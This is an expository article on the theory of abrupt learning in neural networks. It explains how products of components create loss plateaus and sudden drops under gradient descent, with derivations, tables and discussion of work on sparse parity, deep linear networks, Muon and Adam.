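# Why multiplicative and compositional structure makes gradient learning abrupt

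## Gradient descent, learning curves and the puzzle of sudden learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples, and a learning curve plots the network's error against the number of steps. Many learning curves drop fast and then flatten out, but others stay flat for most of training and then fall nearly all the way in a short stretch. One family of theories attributes this second shape to tasks in which the parts a network learns reduce its error only in combination.

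In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on a task called sparse parity. Each input was a string of 50 random bits, and the correct answer depended on whether an even or odd number of three particular bits were switched on. The three bits were the same every time, but they were not marked in the data. For most of training the networks were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Then the error fell rapidly to zero.

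Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, got the same shape from a very small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The model read 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. They kept the learning rate, the multiplier that sets how far the weights move at each step, at 0.0001 and drew 256 fresh examples per step. The error barely moved between steps 50 and 150, then fell sharply, although the training procedure had not changed. During the plateau, the model did slightly better than chance because it had learned early to produce the first output, which is a copy of the first input. It still did poorly on the rest. Its attention weights, which govern how much each earlier position contributes to an output, were also shifting towards the right positions. Researchers use the term hidden progress for steady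 change inside a model that does not yet show in its error.

Much larger models also learn suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this in language models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for good answers. The models went through a long phase with very little reward signal, and then the share of problems they fully solved surged. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a matching theorem for training on a mix of shorter and longer problems. It shows that the reward for each new length stays near zero for a while before the model rapidly masters that length.

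These papers do not always use "grokking" in its older sense. In that sense, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) defines it, a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training examples early but does well on unseen ones only much later. Gopalani and Hu's model never saw the same batch twice, so its training and test curves coincide, and overfitting cannot have caused the delay in its learning.

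### Loss, gradient and gradient flow

The loss is one number for how wrong the network is. With weights $\theta$ and $P$ examples,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\ell\big(y_i,\,f(x_i;\theta)\big),$$

where $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the mismatch, such as the squared difference. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight:

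$$\nabla L=\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1},\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_2},\dots\right).$$

A positive entry means that raising that weight slightly would raise the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves every weight against its slope,

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. In practice the slope usually comes from a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

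A fixed $\eta$ does not fix the distance travelled. The length of each step is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, so a network on flat ground hardly moves. (Gopalani and Hu used Adam, a variant that rescales the step for each weight separately, and saw similar curves with plain SGD.)

For the mathematics it helps to let $\eta$ shrink towards zero while measuring time as $t=\eta\times$ the number of steps. The jumps then merge into a smooth path, gradient flow, which obeys a differential equation:

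$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives $dL/dt=-\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. A plateau is therefore a long stretch of small gradient. The puzzle is then why the gradient is almost zero while the network is still far from a good solution.

Gradient flow follows a smooth path, whereas real training takes finite steps, so using flow to approximate training needs justification. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, justify the approximation by requiring a learning rate so small that the weights barely change during one pass through the data. The combined effect of the many small updates is then close to that of their average. Outside such conditions, extending a result from gradient flow to gradient descent requires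 a separate proof. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026), a study of learning on plateaus, makes this point about one of its own candidate explanations, noting that a curve derived from gradient flow does not establish how gradient descent with a fixed step behaves. Barak and colleagues likewise prove their plateau result for gradient flow and give a separate theorem for SGD.

### A single component learns without a plateau

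Take the smallest possible learner, a model with one weight $a$ that ought to equal a target $s$, and with loss $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$. The downhill slope is $s-a$, the remaining error itself, so gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=s-a,\qquad a(t)=s-(s-a_0)\,e^{-t},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. The loss shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. Half of it is gone by $t\approx0.35$ and 99% by $t\approx2.3$. With actual steps and $\eta=0.01$, each step removes 1% of the remaining error, and the loss halves in 35 steps. Progress is fastest at the very start, when the error is largest, and slows from there. There is no plateau at any choice of $s$ or $a_0$, and a worse starting point only makes the initial slope steeper.

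Saxe and colleagues show that a linear network with one layer of weights, given uncorrelated inputs, splits into independent input-output associations, each of which follows this same exponential curve. With a second layer, the curves become S-shaped (sigmoidal). An earlier paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), had already derived long plateaus and stage-like transitions in multilayer linear networks.

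### What counts as abrupt

Slow learning need not be abrupt. Multiply the one-weight loss by 0.001 and everything takes a thousand times as long, but the curve keeps its shape and is still steepest at the start. A useful measure of abruptness should ignore that kind of stretching. A ratio does:

$$\text{abruptness ratio}=\frac{\text{duration of the rapid phase}}{\text{wait before it}}.$$

A smaller ratio of the rapid phase's length to the time before it means more abrupt learning. If the rapid phase runs from 5% to 95% of the final value, a single weight that starts at zero enters it at $t\approx0.05$ and leaves it at $t\approx3.0$, so its ratio is about 57. A sudden gain has a ratio well below 1.

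The cut-offs are arbitrary (10% and 90% would give about 21), so theorists tend to study how a ratio behaves in some limit. Saxe and colleagues divide the transition time by the total learning time. As the initial strength of an association goes to zero, this fraction tends to 0 in the two-layer network and to roughly 1 in the one-layer network. In the related model of *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), the wait grows with the logarithm of one over the initial scale, while the transition time does not depend on the initial scale. Making the initial scale a thousand times smaller, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only doubles the wait and leaves the transition time unchanged.

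*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies the recovery of one hidden direction in $d$ dimensions. It separates a "search" phase, which lasts until the estimate has a clear correlation with the truth, from the "descent" that follows. Descent needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. The number needed for search depends on how flat the loss is around a typical random start. The paper measures this flatness by the information exponent, which is the order of the first non-vanishing term in the expansion of the loss there. At an exponent of 2 or more, the ratio of descent data to search data goes to zero as $d$ grows. At an exponent of 3, it shrinks like $1/d$, up to constants.

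Barak and colleagues study a version of this for parity, using an idealised network that multiplies $m$ linear functions, each reading its own block of $n/m$ input bits. For $m\ge3$, the error under gradient flow is 49% or worse for all but a fraction of order $(n/m)^{1-m/2}$ of the time. With three relevant bits, that fraction scales as one over the square root of the block size, and with four, as one over the block size.

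### Linear and logarithmic time

Papers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis, which can make a learning curve appear to have a plateau when it has none. If we plot the one-weight learner on a log scale from $t=0.001$ to $t=10$, the weight covers less than 10% of the distance in the left half of the plot, up to $t=0.1$, and the full curve looks S-shaped. The plateau appears only because the first hundredth of the run takes up half the axis.

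A log axis can still show how abrupt learning is through the width of the rise. The flat part on the left tells us little, since almost any curve has one. The time when the rapid phase ends, divided by the time when it begins, equals one plus the abruptness ratio. For the single weight that factor is 58, so the rise spans nearly two powers of ten. For a skill with a ratio of 0.1 the factor is 1.1, and the rise looks nearly vertical wherever it falls on the axis.

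Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, object that demonstrations of sudden abilities usually plot compute or training steps on a log scale, so they looked for a transition on a linear scale. They report one in statistics such as average word length for a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. The transition did not appear in the ordinary loss curve, so this is weaker evidence of sudden learning than the cases above.

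The metric on the vertical axis also affects how abrupt learning looks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* cites the observation that grokking often looks striking because of the choice of metric, and that standard loss plots are less remarkable.

### Additive and multiplicative tasks

Now give the model several components. (A component can be a weight, a vector, a matrix or a whole attention head; here single numbers will do.) In an additive task each component earns its own reduction in loss:

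$$L=\tfrac12(s_1-a_1)^2+\tfrac12(s_2-a_2)^2+\dots$$

The slope for $a_1$ depends only on $a_1$, so each component's error decays exponentially at its own rate. Terms with more weight shrink faster, so the total loss can have a long tail. But it cannot plateau and then drop, because every term falls fastest at the start, and so does their sum.

In a multiplicative task the useful output is a product of components, and one missing component cancels the benefit of the rest:

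$$L=\tfrac12(s-a_1a_2\cdots a_m)^2,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1}=(s-a_1a_2\cdots a_m)\;a_2\cdots a_m.$$

The slope still includes the remaining error, but now multiplied by the other components. If $s=1$ and three components each equal 0.1, the push on $a_1$ is about 0.01, compared with 0.9 in an additive task with the same target. If the other two components rise to 0.5, the push on $a_1$ grows to about 0.24, even though $a_1$ itself has not changed.

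Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred will do. The clicks make the problem additive. The analogy to gradient descent is imperfect, because a sound lock gives no feedback on a partly correct combination, whereas a product of small non-zero numbers has a small non-zero slope that gradient descent can follow instead of searching blindly.

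Whether a task is multiplicative depends on the model as much as on the data. Saxe and colleagues' one-layer and two-layer networks can represent the same linear functions, if the middle layer is wide enough, and can train on the same examples. But the S-curve appears only in the two-layer network, where the output contains a product of weights.

### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

So far time has meant training time within one run. A second kind of curve compares different models after training. Here the best-known regularity is the scaling law, a power-law fall of the loss with model size, data, compute or training time. For model size $N$ one can write

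$$L(N)=L_\infty+A\,N^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and $A$ and $\gamma$ come from a fit to measurements. If $\gamma$ were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would remove about 21% of whatever reducible loss remained. Nothing in such a curve jumps.

Particular abilities often do improve abruptly. An ability emerges with scale when smaller trained models lack it and larger ones have it, with a sharp change between them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked performance both over training and across model sizes. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each. One test was to continue a repeated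 sequence of numbers correctly. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the initialisation, while all ten models learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that occurs entirely between two consecutive checkpoints after step 50,000 has an abruptness ratio of at most 0.02.

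These observations leave two questions. The first is why a model learns a single skill suddenly, even though gradient descent takes small steps and a lone component learns fastest at the beginning. The second is how the total loss can fall so smoothly when the model learns its skills in jumps.

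## Two components that only help together

A model with only two weights can learn suddenly under small steps, provided that its output is their product. Call the weights $a$ and $b$, the target $S$ and the output $R=ab$. With $S=1$, $R$ is the skill strength, the share of the target that the output contains. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

$$L=\tfrac12(S-ab)^2,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=b\,(S-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(S-ab).$$

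As in any multiplicative task, each weight's speed has the other weight as a factor. Growth in $a$ therefore makes $b$ grow faster, and the larger $b$ then makes $a$ grow faster.

The product rule turns the two equations into one for the output, $dR/dt=(a^2+b^2)(S-R)$. If the weights are equal, $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both $R$, so

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=2R\,(S-R),\qquad R(t)=\frac{S}{1+\left(\dfrac{S}{R(0)}-1\right)e^{-2St}}.$$

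This is the logistic curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived it for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, along with the exact time the output takes to go from one value to another.

While $R$ is small, it grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.35 time units at $S=1$. Starting from 0.001, six doublings bring it to about 0.064, but the loss has fallen by only 12%. Another three doubling times take $R$ most of the way to one half. The loss falls fastest when $R$ reaches a third of the target, and $R$ rises fastest at half the target. After that, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, as it does for a single weight.

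The time to half strength is $\frac{1}{2S}\ln\!\big(\frac{S}{R(0)}-1\big)$. The rise from 10% to 90% takes $\frac{\ln 81}{2S}$, which does not contain the starting value at all. For $S=1$:

| Starting strength $R(0)$ | Time to half strength | Rise from 10% to 90% | Abruptness ratio (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.000000000001 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 0.24 |

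So the wait grows with the logarithm of $1/R(0)$ and the rise stays the same. Because a logarithm grows slowly, a sharp gain requires a tiny starting strength. An abruptness ratio of 0.1 would need a starting strength of about $10^{-27}$. A ratio of 0.02, the bound for a rise between two late Pythia checkpoints, would need about $10^{-129}$, which no real initialisation comes near. Two balanced weights therefore explain the S-shape of a sudden gain better than its sharpness. The wait is much longer for products of three or more factors, which the next section covers.

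A single weight takes as long to approach a weak target as a strong one, but here all learning times scale with $1/S$. If the target and the starting strength are both ten times smaller, learning takes ten times as long.

### Leaving the flat region around zero

Setting $a=b$ looks like a special case, but small starts drift towards it. While both weights are small the error is close to $S$, and adding and subtracting the two equations gives

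$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt}\approx S\,(a+b),\qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt}\approx -S\,(a-b).$$

The sum of the two weights grows and their difference shrinks. Suppose $a=0.05$ and $b=-0.01$. Their product has the wrong sign, but their sum is positive, so $b$ soon crosses zero. The two weights then rise together, roughly as if both had started at 0.02. The weights go to zero and stay there only if they start exactly opposite, with $a=-b$.

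At $a=b=0$ both gradients vanish, although the loss is still $\tfrac12S^2$. The loss falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. The plateau lasts as long as gradient descent takes to get away from it.

A two-layer linear network has many weights, but it can behave like a collection of such pairs. Its target matrix consists of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the layers start out aligned with the target, a separate pair of equations governs each direction. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* also compares the formula with simulations that start without this alignment. Linear networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, and networks with a non-linear (tanh) hidden layer learned in similar stages.

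A randomly initialized network can follow the formula because it aligns with the target early in training. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves this for very large matrices in the limit of a small initial scale $\rho$. The network's directions first turn towards those of the target while the loss stays constant. The network then learns a direction of strength $x$ at about time $\ln(1/\rho)/(2x)$, which is the two-weight waiting time with $S=x$ and $R(0)=\rho$. By this stage the directions are aligned, so the remaining loss comes only from strengths the network has not yet learned.

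This is hidden progress that can be calculated exactly, and a different metric can reveal it. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) shows that a deep linear network can, very early in training, assign inputs to the same classes as the best possible linear solution, while its outputs are still close to zero and the loss has barely changed. This is possible because classification depends on which output is largest, and tiny outputs can already be in the right order.

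### A matrix of rank one

The next step up from two numbers is two vectors. A rank-one matrix is an outer product: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $S\,u_i v_j$, where here $u$ and $v$ have length 1. A model that has to learn this matrix as a product of its own vectors $x$ and $y$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=S\,(v\cdot y)\,u-|y|^2x,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=S\,(u\cdot x)\,v-|x|^2y.$$

The first term pulls $x$ towards $u$, but only in proportion to how far $y$ already points along $v$. The second term shrinks $x$ in every direction. Now split each vector into a right part, along its target, and a wrong part at right angles to it. With $p=u\cdot x$ and $q=v\cdot y$ for the right parts, and $x_\perp$ for the wrong part of $x$,

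$$\frac{dp}{dt}=S\,q-|y|^2p,\qquad \frac{dx_\perp}{dt}=-|y|^2x_\perp.$$

The wrong part can only decay, while the right parts make each other grow, as $a$ and $b$ did. At the start, the wrong part is far larger. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a right part of about 0.1, so about 99% of its squared length is in the wrong part.

With $S=1$ and two such vectors, the loss starts near 1. Half comes from the missing target and half from the irrelevant matrix that the random vectors produce. As the irrelevant matrix fades, the loss drops towards one half. The right parts hardly grow during this time, because at these lengths the shrinking term cancels the growth of $p+q$ until the wrong parts have decayed. The loss then stays near one half while $p$ and $q$ make each other grow. Once they dominate, $x$ and $y$ point along their targets, the equations reduce to those for $a$ and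 $b$, and the loss falls a second time along a logistic curve. Simulations with random high-dimensional vectors follow this course.

The size of the early drop depends on the initial length of the vectors. If both start at length 0.1, the irrelevant matrix contributes 0.00005 to the loss, so a plot shows only the plateau and the final drop.

### Higher rank

A matrix of rank $k$ is a sum of $k$ such outer products, and the model now fits it with $k$ pairs of vectors. In informal simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, the loss curve for rank 10 looked much like the one for rank 1, but with a longer plateau. At rank 100, which is full rank, there was no plateau, and the loss went straight from its early exponential fall into a slow power-law tail.

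Two things change near full rank. The model's random vectors together span the whole space, so every target direction overlaps with some of them at the start and receives a usable gradient. The directions also differ in strength, and the model starts learning them at different times, so many separate drops merge into one gradual decline. Higher rank did not always shorten the plateau in these runs, since it lengthened from rank 1 to rank 10 before vanishing at rank 100.

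Full rank also doesn't remove the plateau when the initial weights are tiny. According to the timing in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, the loss stays flat until the strongest direction starts to grow rapidly, at about $\ln(1/\rho)$ divided by twice its strength, however many weaker directions follow. A spread of strengths makes the loss fall gradually after that, but removing the plateau also requires the weights to start at a reasonable size.

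### Four matrices in a toy attention head

An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, depends on four matrices. The query and key matrices multiply to determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices multiply to determine what it passes on. A toy version drops the data and the softmax (the step that turns scores into attention weights) and asks only that the head match a target head. Write $P$ for the product of the first pair of matrices, $Q$ for the product of the second, and $P^*$ and $Q^*$ for their targets. Up to a constant, the loss is

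$$L=|P|^2|Q|^2-2\,\langle P^*,P\rangle\,\langle Q^*,Q\rangle,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures the overlap of two matrices by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The first term shrinks everything, like the decay of the wrong part above. The second pushes $P$ towards $P^*$ with a strength set by the overlap of $Q$ with $Q^*$. For random matrices that overlap is close to zero, so the reading half of the head gets almost no useful gradient until the writing half is partly right, and the reverse holds too. Since $P$ and $Q$ are themselves products, the same dependence recurs within each half.

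The overlap can also start out negative, in which case the gradient pushes $P$ away from its target. Training can still succeed, because flipping the sign of both halves leaves the head unchanged, so $-P^*$ with $-Q^*$ is as good a solution as the original. In simulations at rank 2, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. The loss function is artificial, so the simulations show only that the product structure is enough to produce this pattern.

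### Unbalanced layers and large initial values

The two-weight model also makes clear when the feedback fails. Its equations imply that $a\,da/dt=b\,db/dt$, so the difference $C=a^2-b^2$ never changes during training. The output then obeys

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\sqrt{C^2+4R^2}\;(S-R).$$

With $C=0$ this is the logistic equation. If $|C|$ is much larger than $S$, the square root barely changes as $R$ grows, and the output approaches its target exponentially, like a single weight. For $S=1$, $a=10$ and $b=0$, the small weight rises to 0.1 and the large one moves by less than 0.001. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in whole layers, where the heavier layer stays almost fixed and nearly all the learning happens in the lighter one. Researchers call this nearly linear behaviour the lazy regime, and they call the behaviour with feedback the rich regime. A mild imbalance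 between small weights is not enough to produce the lazy regime. Starting from $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, the model still takes about 3.0 time units to reach half strength.

Large initial weights have a similar effect, even in a model whose output starts at zero. Take two pairs, with output $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$, that start at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their contributions cancel, but every weight has a large partner, so the output starts changing at a speed of $4S$. Nam and colleagues analyse many such pairs at once and find that the outcome depends on the size of the initial weights relative to the target. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, each pair has to move only a little, so the feedback stays weak. However, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that suitable initial values can make narrow networks lazy and keep infinitely wide ones out of the lazy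 regime.

Removing this plateau can introduce a different delay. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* considers initial values of a large size $\alpha$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights. The network fits its training data within a time of order $1/\alpha^2$, but its first solution does badly on new data. Around time $2\ln(\alpha)/\lambda$ it switches to a solution that generalises, and the switch is quick compared with the wait. This delayed generalisation is grokking in the older sense. Nam and colleagues cite experiments in which smaller weights relative to the target removed the delay in an image classifier and in a transformer that learned modular addition.

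### Other losses and weight decay

The early plateau does not depend on squared error. For any smooth loss $\ell$ of the output $ab$, the negative gradient with respect to $a$ is $-\ell'(ab)\,b$. A different loss changes the factor $-\ell'(ab)$, which both weights share, but the factor $b$ remains.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the right answer. For a single yes-or-no question, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-ab})$. The gradients of $a$ and $b$ share a factor that starts at about one half, so the output still grows exponentially from a small value. Late in training, the output keeps increasing ever more slowly instead of settling at a fixed target. With several classes, the directions also interfere with each other. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) proves that they follow independent sigmoidal curves only while the weights are small, and that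 even from a small start the network soon leaves this range. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) compares cross-entropy with squared error in a model with two parameters. Cross-entropy made the dynamics much harder to analyse, but simulations reproduced the same scaling behaviour. In informal runs of the matrix toy with cross-entropy, training had two plateaus at rank 2 and had trouble reaching the solution at all at rank 10. At full rank, it behaved the same as with squared error.

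Weight decay, a standard addition to training, pulls every weight towards zero at a rate $\lambda$ times its size. For two equal weights it turns the logistic equation into

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=2R\,(S-\lambda-R).$$

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ lengthens the plateau and leaves the final output $\lambda$ below the target. With $S=1$ and an initial output of 0.001, the time to reach half the final strength rises from 3.5 without decay to 6.2 at $\lambda=0.5$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $S$, the output never grows, even though learning the target would still reduce the original loss. A single weight under the same decay would learn a shrunken version of any target, however weak. In informal runs on the rank-one matrix, weight decay also prolonged the early phase in which the random start fades.

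### Optimizers that rescale the step

The argument so far assumes that a small gradient produces a small step, which is not true of Muon, an optimizer now common in large-scale training. Muon rescales each matrix update so that all its directions have equal size. For one pair of positive weights, the update then depends only on the sign of the error. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) shows that $a$ and $b$ therefore rise at constant speed, however close to zero they start. In units where each weight moves by 1 per unit of time, the pair reaches half strength at time 0.68 when it starts at $R=0.001$ and at 0.71 when it starts at $R=0.000001$. The logarithmic wait disappears, and the abruptness ratio is about 3.4. The steps also stay the same size near the target, so the weights oscillate around it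 until the learning rate is lowered.

The slow route has some advantages. Gradient descent learns a matrix one direction at a time, strongest first, while Muon raises all directions together and finishes the weakest first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small linear network to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network found the structure common to all formats and handled the unseen pairings correctly. With a simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings just as well but failed on the rest. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise of small batches brings back strongest-first learning under Muon, so the contrast also depends on batch size.

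Adam, which many experiments in this field use, lies between the two. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) analyses an idealised version without the running average. In that version, gradients well above $\epsilon$ produce steps of nearly constant size, as with Muon on a single pair, while gradients far below $\epsilon$ produce steps proportional to their size, and the slow start returns. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports that, with a product of three weights per feature, gradient descent with a small learning rate took far longer than Adam to leave the saddle near zero.

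Training with Adam can still plateau, as it did for Gopalani and Hu's transformer. In a few informal runs on the matrix toy, from a few random starts, a variant of Adam only sped up the rank-one case, and at rank 100 training plateaued with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. A plausible reason is that vectors, unlike a single pair of numbers, have a direction that training must find. Most of the early gradient concerns the wrong parts, and equalising step sizes does not make the right direction easier to find.

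### The case for solving linear models first

Nam and colleagues build a research programme on this feedback. They study layerwise linear models, whose output is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers stay fixed. The product $ab$ is the simplest case. These models have no non-linear activations, the functions between layers that give ordinary networks most of their expressive power, yet their learning dynamics are non-linear. Nam and colleagues argue that theorists should work out everything layered structure can explain before they turn to activations. As evidence, they show that the same feedback, or its absence, reproduces sudden gains in skill, lazy and rich learning, grokking, and neural collapse (in which a classifier's final features tend to cluster by class).

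They concede that nobody uses these models in practice and that some phenomena may require non-linear activations. Sparse parity does, because no linear function of the input bits computes the parity of three of them, so a purely linear network cannot learn the task. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply the parity functions ready-made and give each skill its own pair $a_kb_k$, an approach that a later section examines. Their model then describes how quickly a network strengthens a feature it already has. An ordinary network must also construct the feature. To match such a network, they had to slow the model's learning by a factor of 22, a constant they fitted to the network's training on a single skill.

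## How the delay grows with the number of components

With two components, the wait before a sudden gain grows only with the logarithm of one over the starting value. A third component makes it far longer. Take $m$ components that all start at the same small value $u_0$ and must multiply to a target of 1. They stay equal throughout training, so a single number $u$ describes them all and the output is $u^m$. The slope for each component is the remaining error times the other $m-1$ components:

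$$\frac{du}{dt}=u^{m-1}\,(1-u^m).$$

While $u$ is small the bracket is close to 1, and what remains of the equation has an exact solution:

$$u(t)=u_0\,e^{t}\ \ (m=2),\qquad u(t)=\Big(u_0^{-(m-2)}-(m-2)\,t\Big)^{-1/(m-2)}\ \ (m\ge3).$$

For two components, $u$ reaches 1 at time $\ln(1/u_0)$. For three or more, the solution shoots up to infinity at a finite time,

$$T=\frac{u_0^{-(m-2)}}{m-2}.$$

In the full equation the factor $1-u^m$ stops the growth at 1, but $T$ is still a good estimate of the wait. For $u_0=0.01$:

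| Components $m$ | Wait | Rise from 5% to 95% | Abruptness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2.7 | 0.0005 |

The ratio includes the wait only until the output reaches 5%, which matters for $m=2$. The rise takes about the same time in all three cases, so nearly all of the extra delay occurs during the plateau. Part of the difference comes from the starting output, which is $10^{-4}$ for two components and $10^{-8}$ for four when each component starts at 0.01. But if all three models start from an output of $10^{-6}$, the waits are still 6.9, 100 and 500 for two, three and four components.

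Adding components fixes a weakness of the two-component model, which could match the late jumps in Pythia only from impossibly small starting values. Three components that start at 0.007 each can produce the same abruptness ratio of 0.02, as can four that start at 0.06 each. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) similarly concludes that two-layer models learn features one after another only if the initial weights are exponentially small, while deeper models need only polynomially small ones.

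### From logarithmic to polynomial waiting

The change between two and three components comes from the relative growth rate, $du/dt$ divided by $u$, which is $u^{m-2}$ early in training. For $m=2$ this rate is 1 however small $u$ is, so every doubling takes 0.69 time units and halving the starting value adds one more doubling. For $m=3$ the relative rate is $u$, so the first doubling is the slowest. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 50 of the 100 time units, the next doubling takes 25, and so on. Halving the starting value doubles the total wait. For $m=4$, halving the starting value quadruples the wait, and the first doubling takes 3,750 of the 5,000 units.

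The saddle at zero is also flatter with three or more components, because all the second derivatives vanish there along with the gradient. Near zero, the loss falls only in proportion to a product of three or more small numbers.

For a fixed starting value $u_0$, each additional component multiplies the delay by roughly $1/u_0$. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) shows that the time gradient descent takes to train a product of single weights can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Its experiments suggest that some networks with wider layers behave the same way.

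Whole layers follow this law too. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) finds that a linear network with initial scale $\alpha$ escapes from zero after a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ if it is shallow, and of order $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ if it has $L>2$ layers. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, derive the same waiting times but find that depth can help after the escape. If much of the target lies along input directions that vary little in the data, the loss of a deeper network falls as a steeper power of time.

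A deep network's delay can be shorter than this, because only the layers that start small affect how the delay scales. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes networks whose first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and whose other layers start at ordinary size. The delay does not depend on $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. The total number of layers changes only the constants, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic delay. The proof covers smooth activations such as tanh, whereas most earlier results of this kind were for linear networks. It requires the target to have some linear correlation with the input, and the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation.

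### A product of linear functions on separate blocks

Sparse parity has no such linear correlation. If each bit is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of $m$ bits is their product, and no single bit predicts it. Barak and colleagues nevertheless solve the training dynamics exactly for the idealised network mentioned earlier, the product of $m$ linear functions on separate blocks of $n'=n/m$ bits, which they call a disjoint-PolyNet:

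$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\langle w_i,x_{P_i}\rangle .$$

Here $x_{P_i}$ is the $i$-th block and $w_i$ are its weights. Each block contains exactly one relevant bit, which we can take to be its first. The label $y$ is the product of these $m$ bits.

The loss is $-y\,f(x)$, called the correlation loss, which rewards an output with the right sign and puts no limit on its size. The average downhill slope for the weights of block $i$ is then

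$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\prod_{j\ne i}\langle w_j,x_{P_j}\rangle\;x_{P_i}\Big].$$

Multiplying this out gives a sum of products of random signs. Such a product averages to zero unless every bit in it appears an even number of times. The label supplies one copy of each relevant bit, so the only terms that survive are those in which every block supplies the second copy. In the other blocks this picks out the relevant weights, and in block $i$ it leaves a slope only for the weight on the relevant bit. Every irrelevant weight has an average slope of exactly zero and keeps its initial value. Writing $v_i$ for the relevant weight of block $i$,

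$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\prod_{j\ne i}v_j .$$

If all the relevant weights start at 1, they follow $dv/dt=v^{m-1}$, the growth law from above without the factor that stops growth. For $m\ge3$ they diverge at time $1/(m-2)$. Weights that start unequal behave similarly, because their squares $v_i^2$ all grow by the same amount, which makes the weights proportionally more equal.

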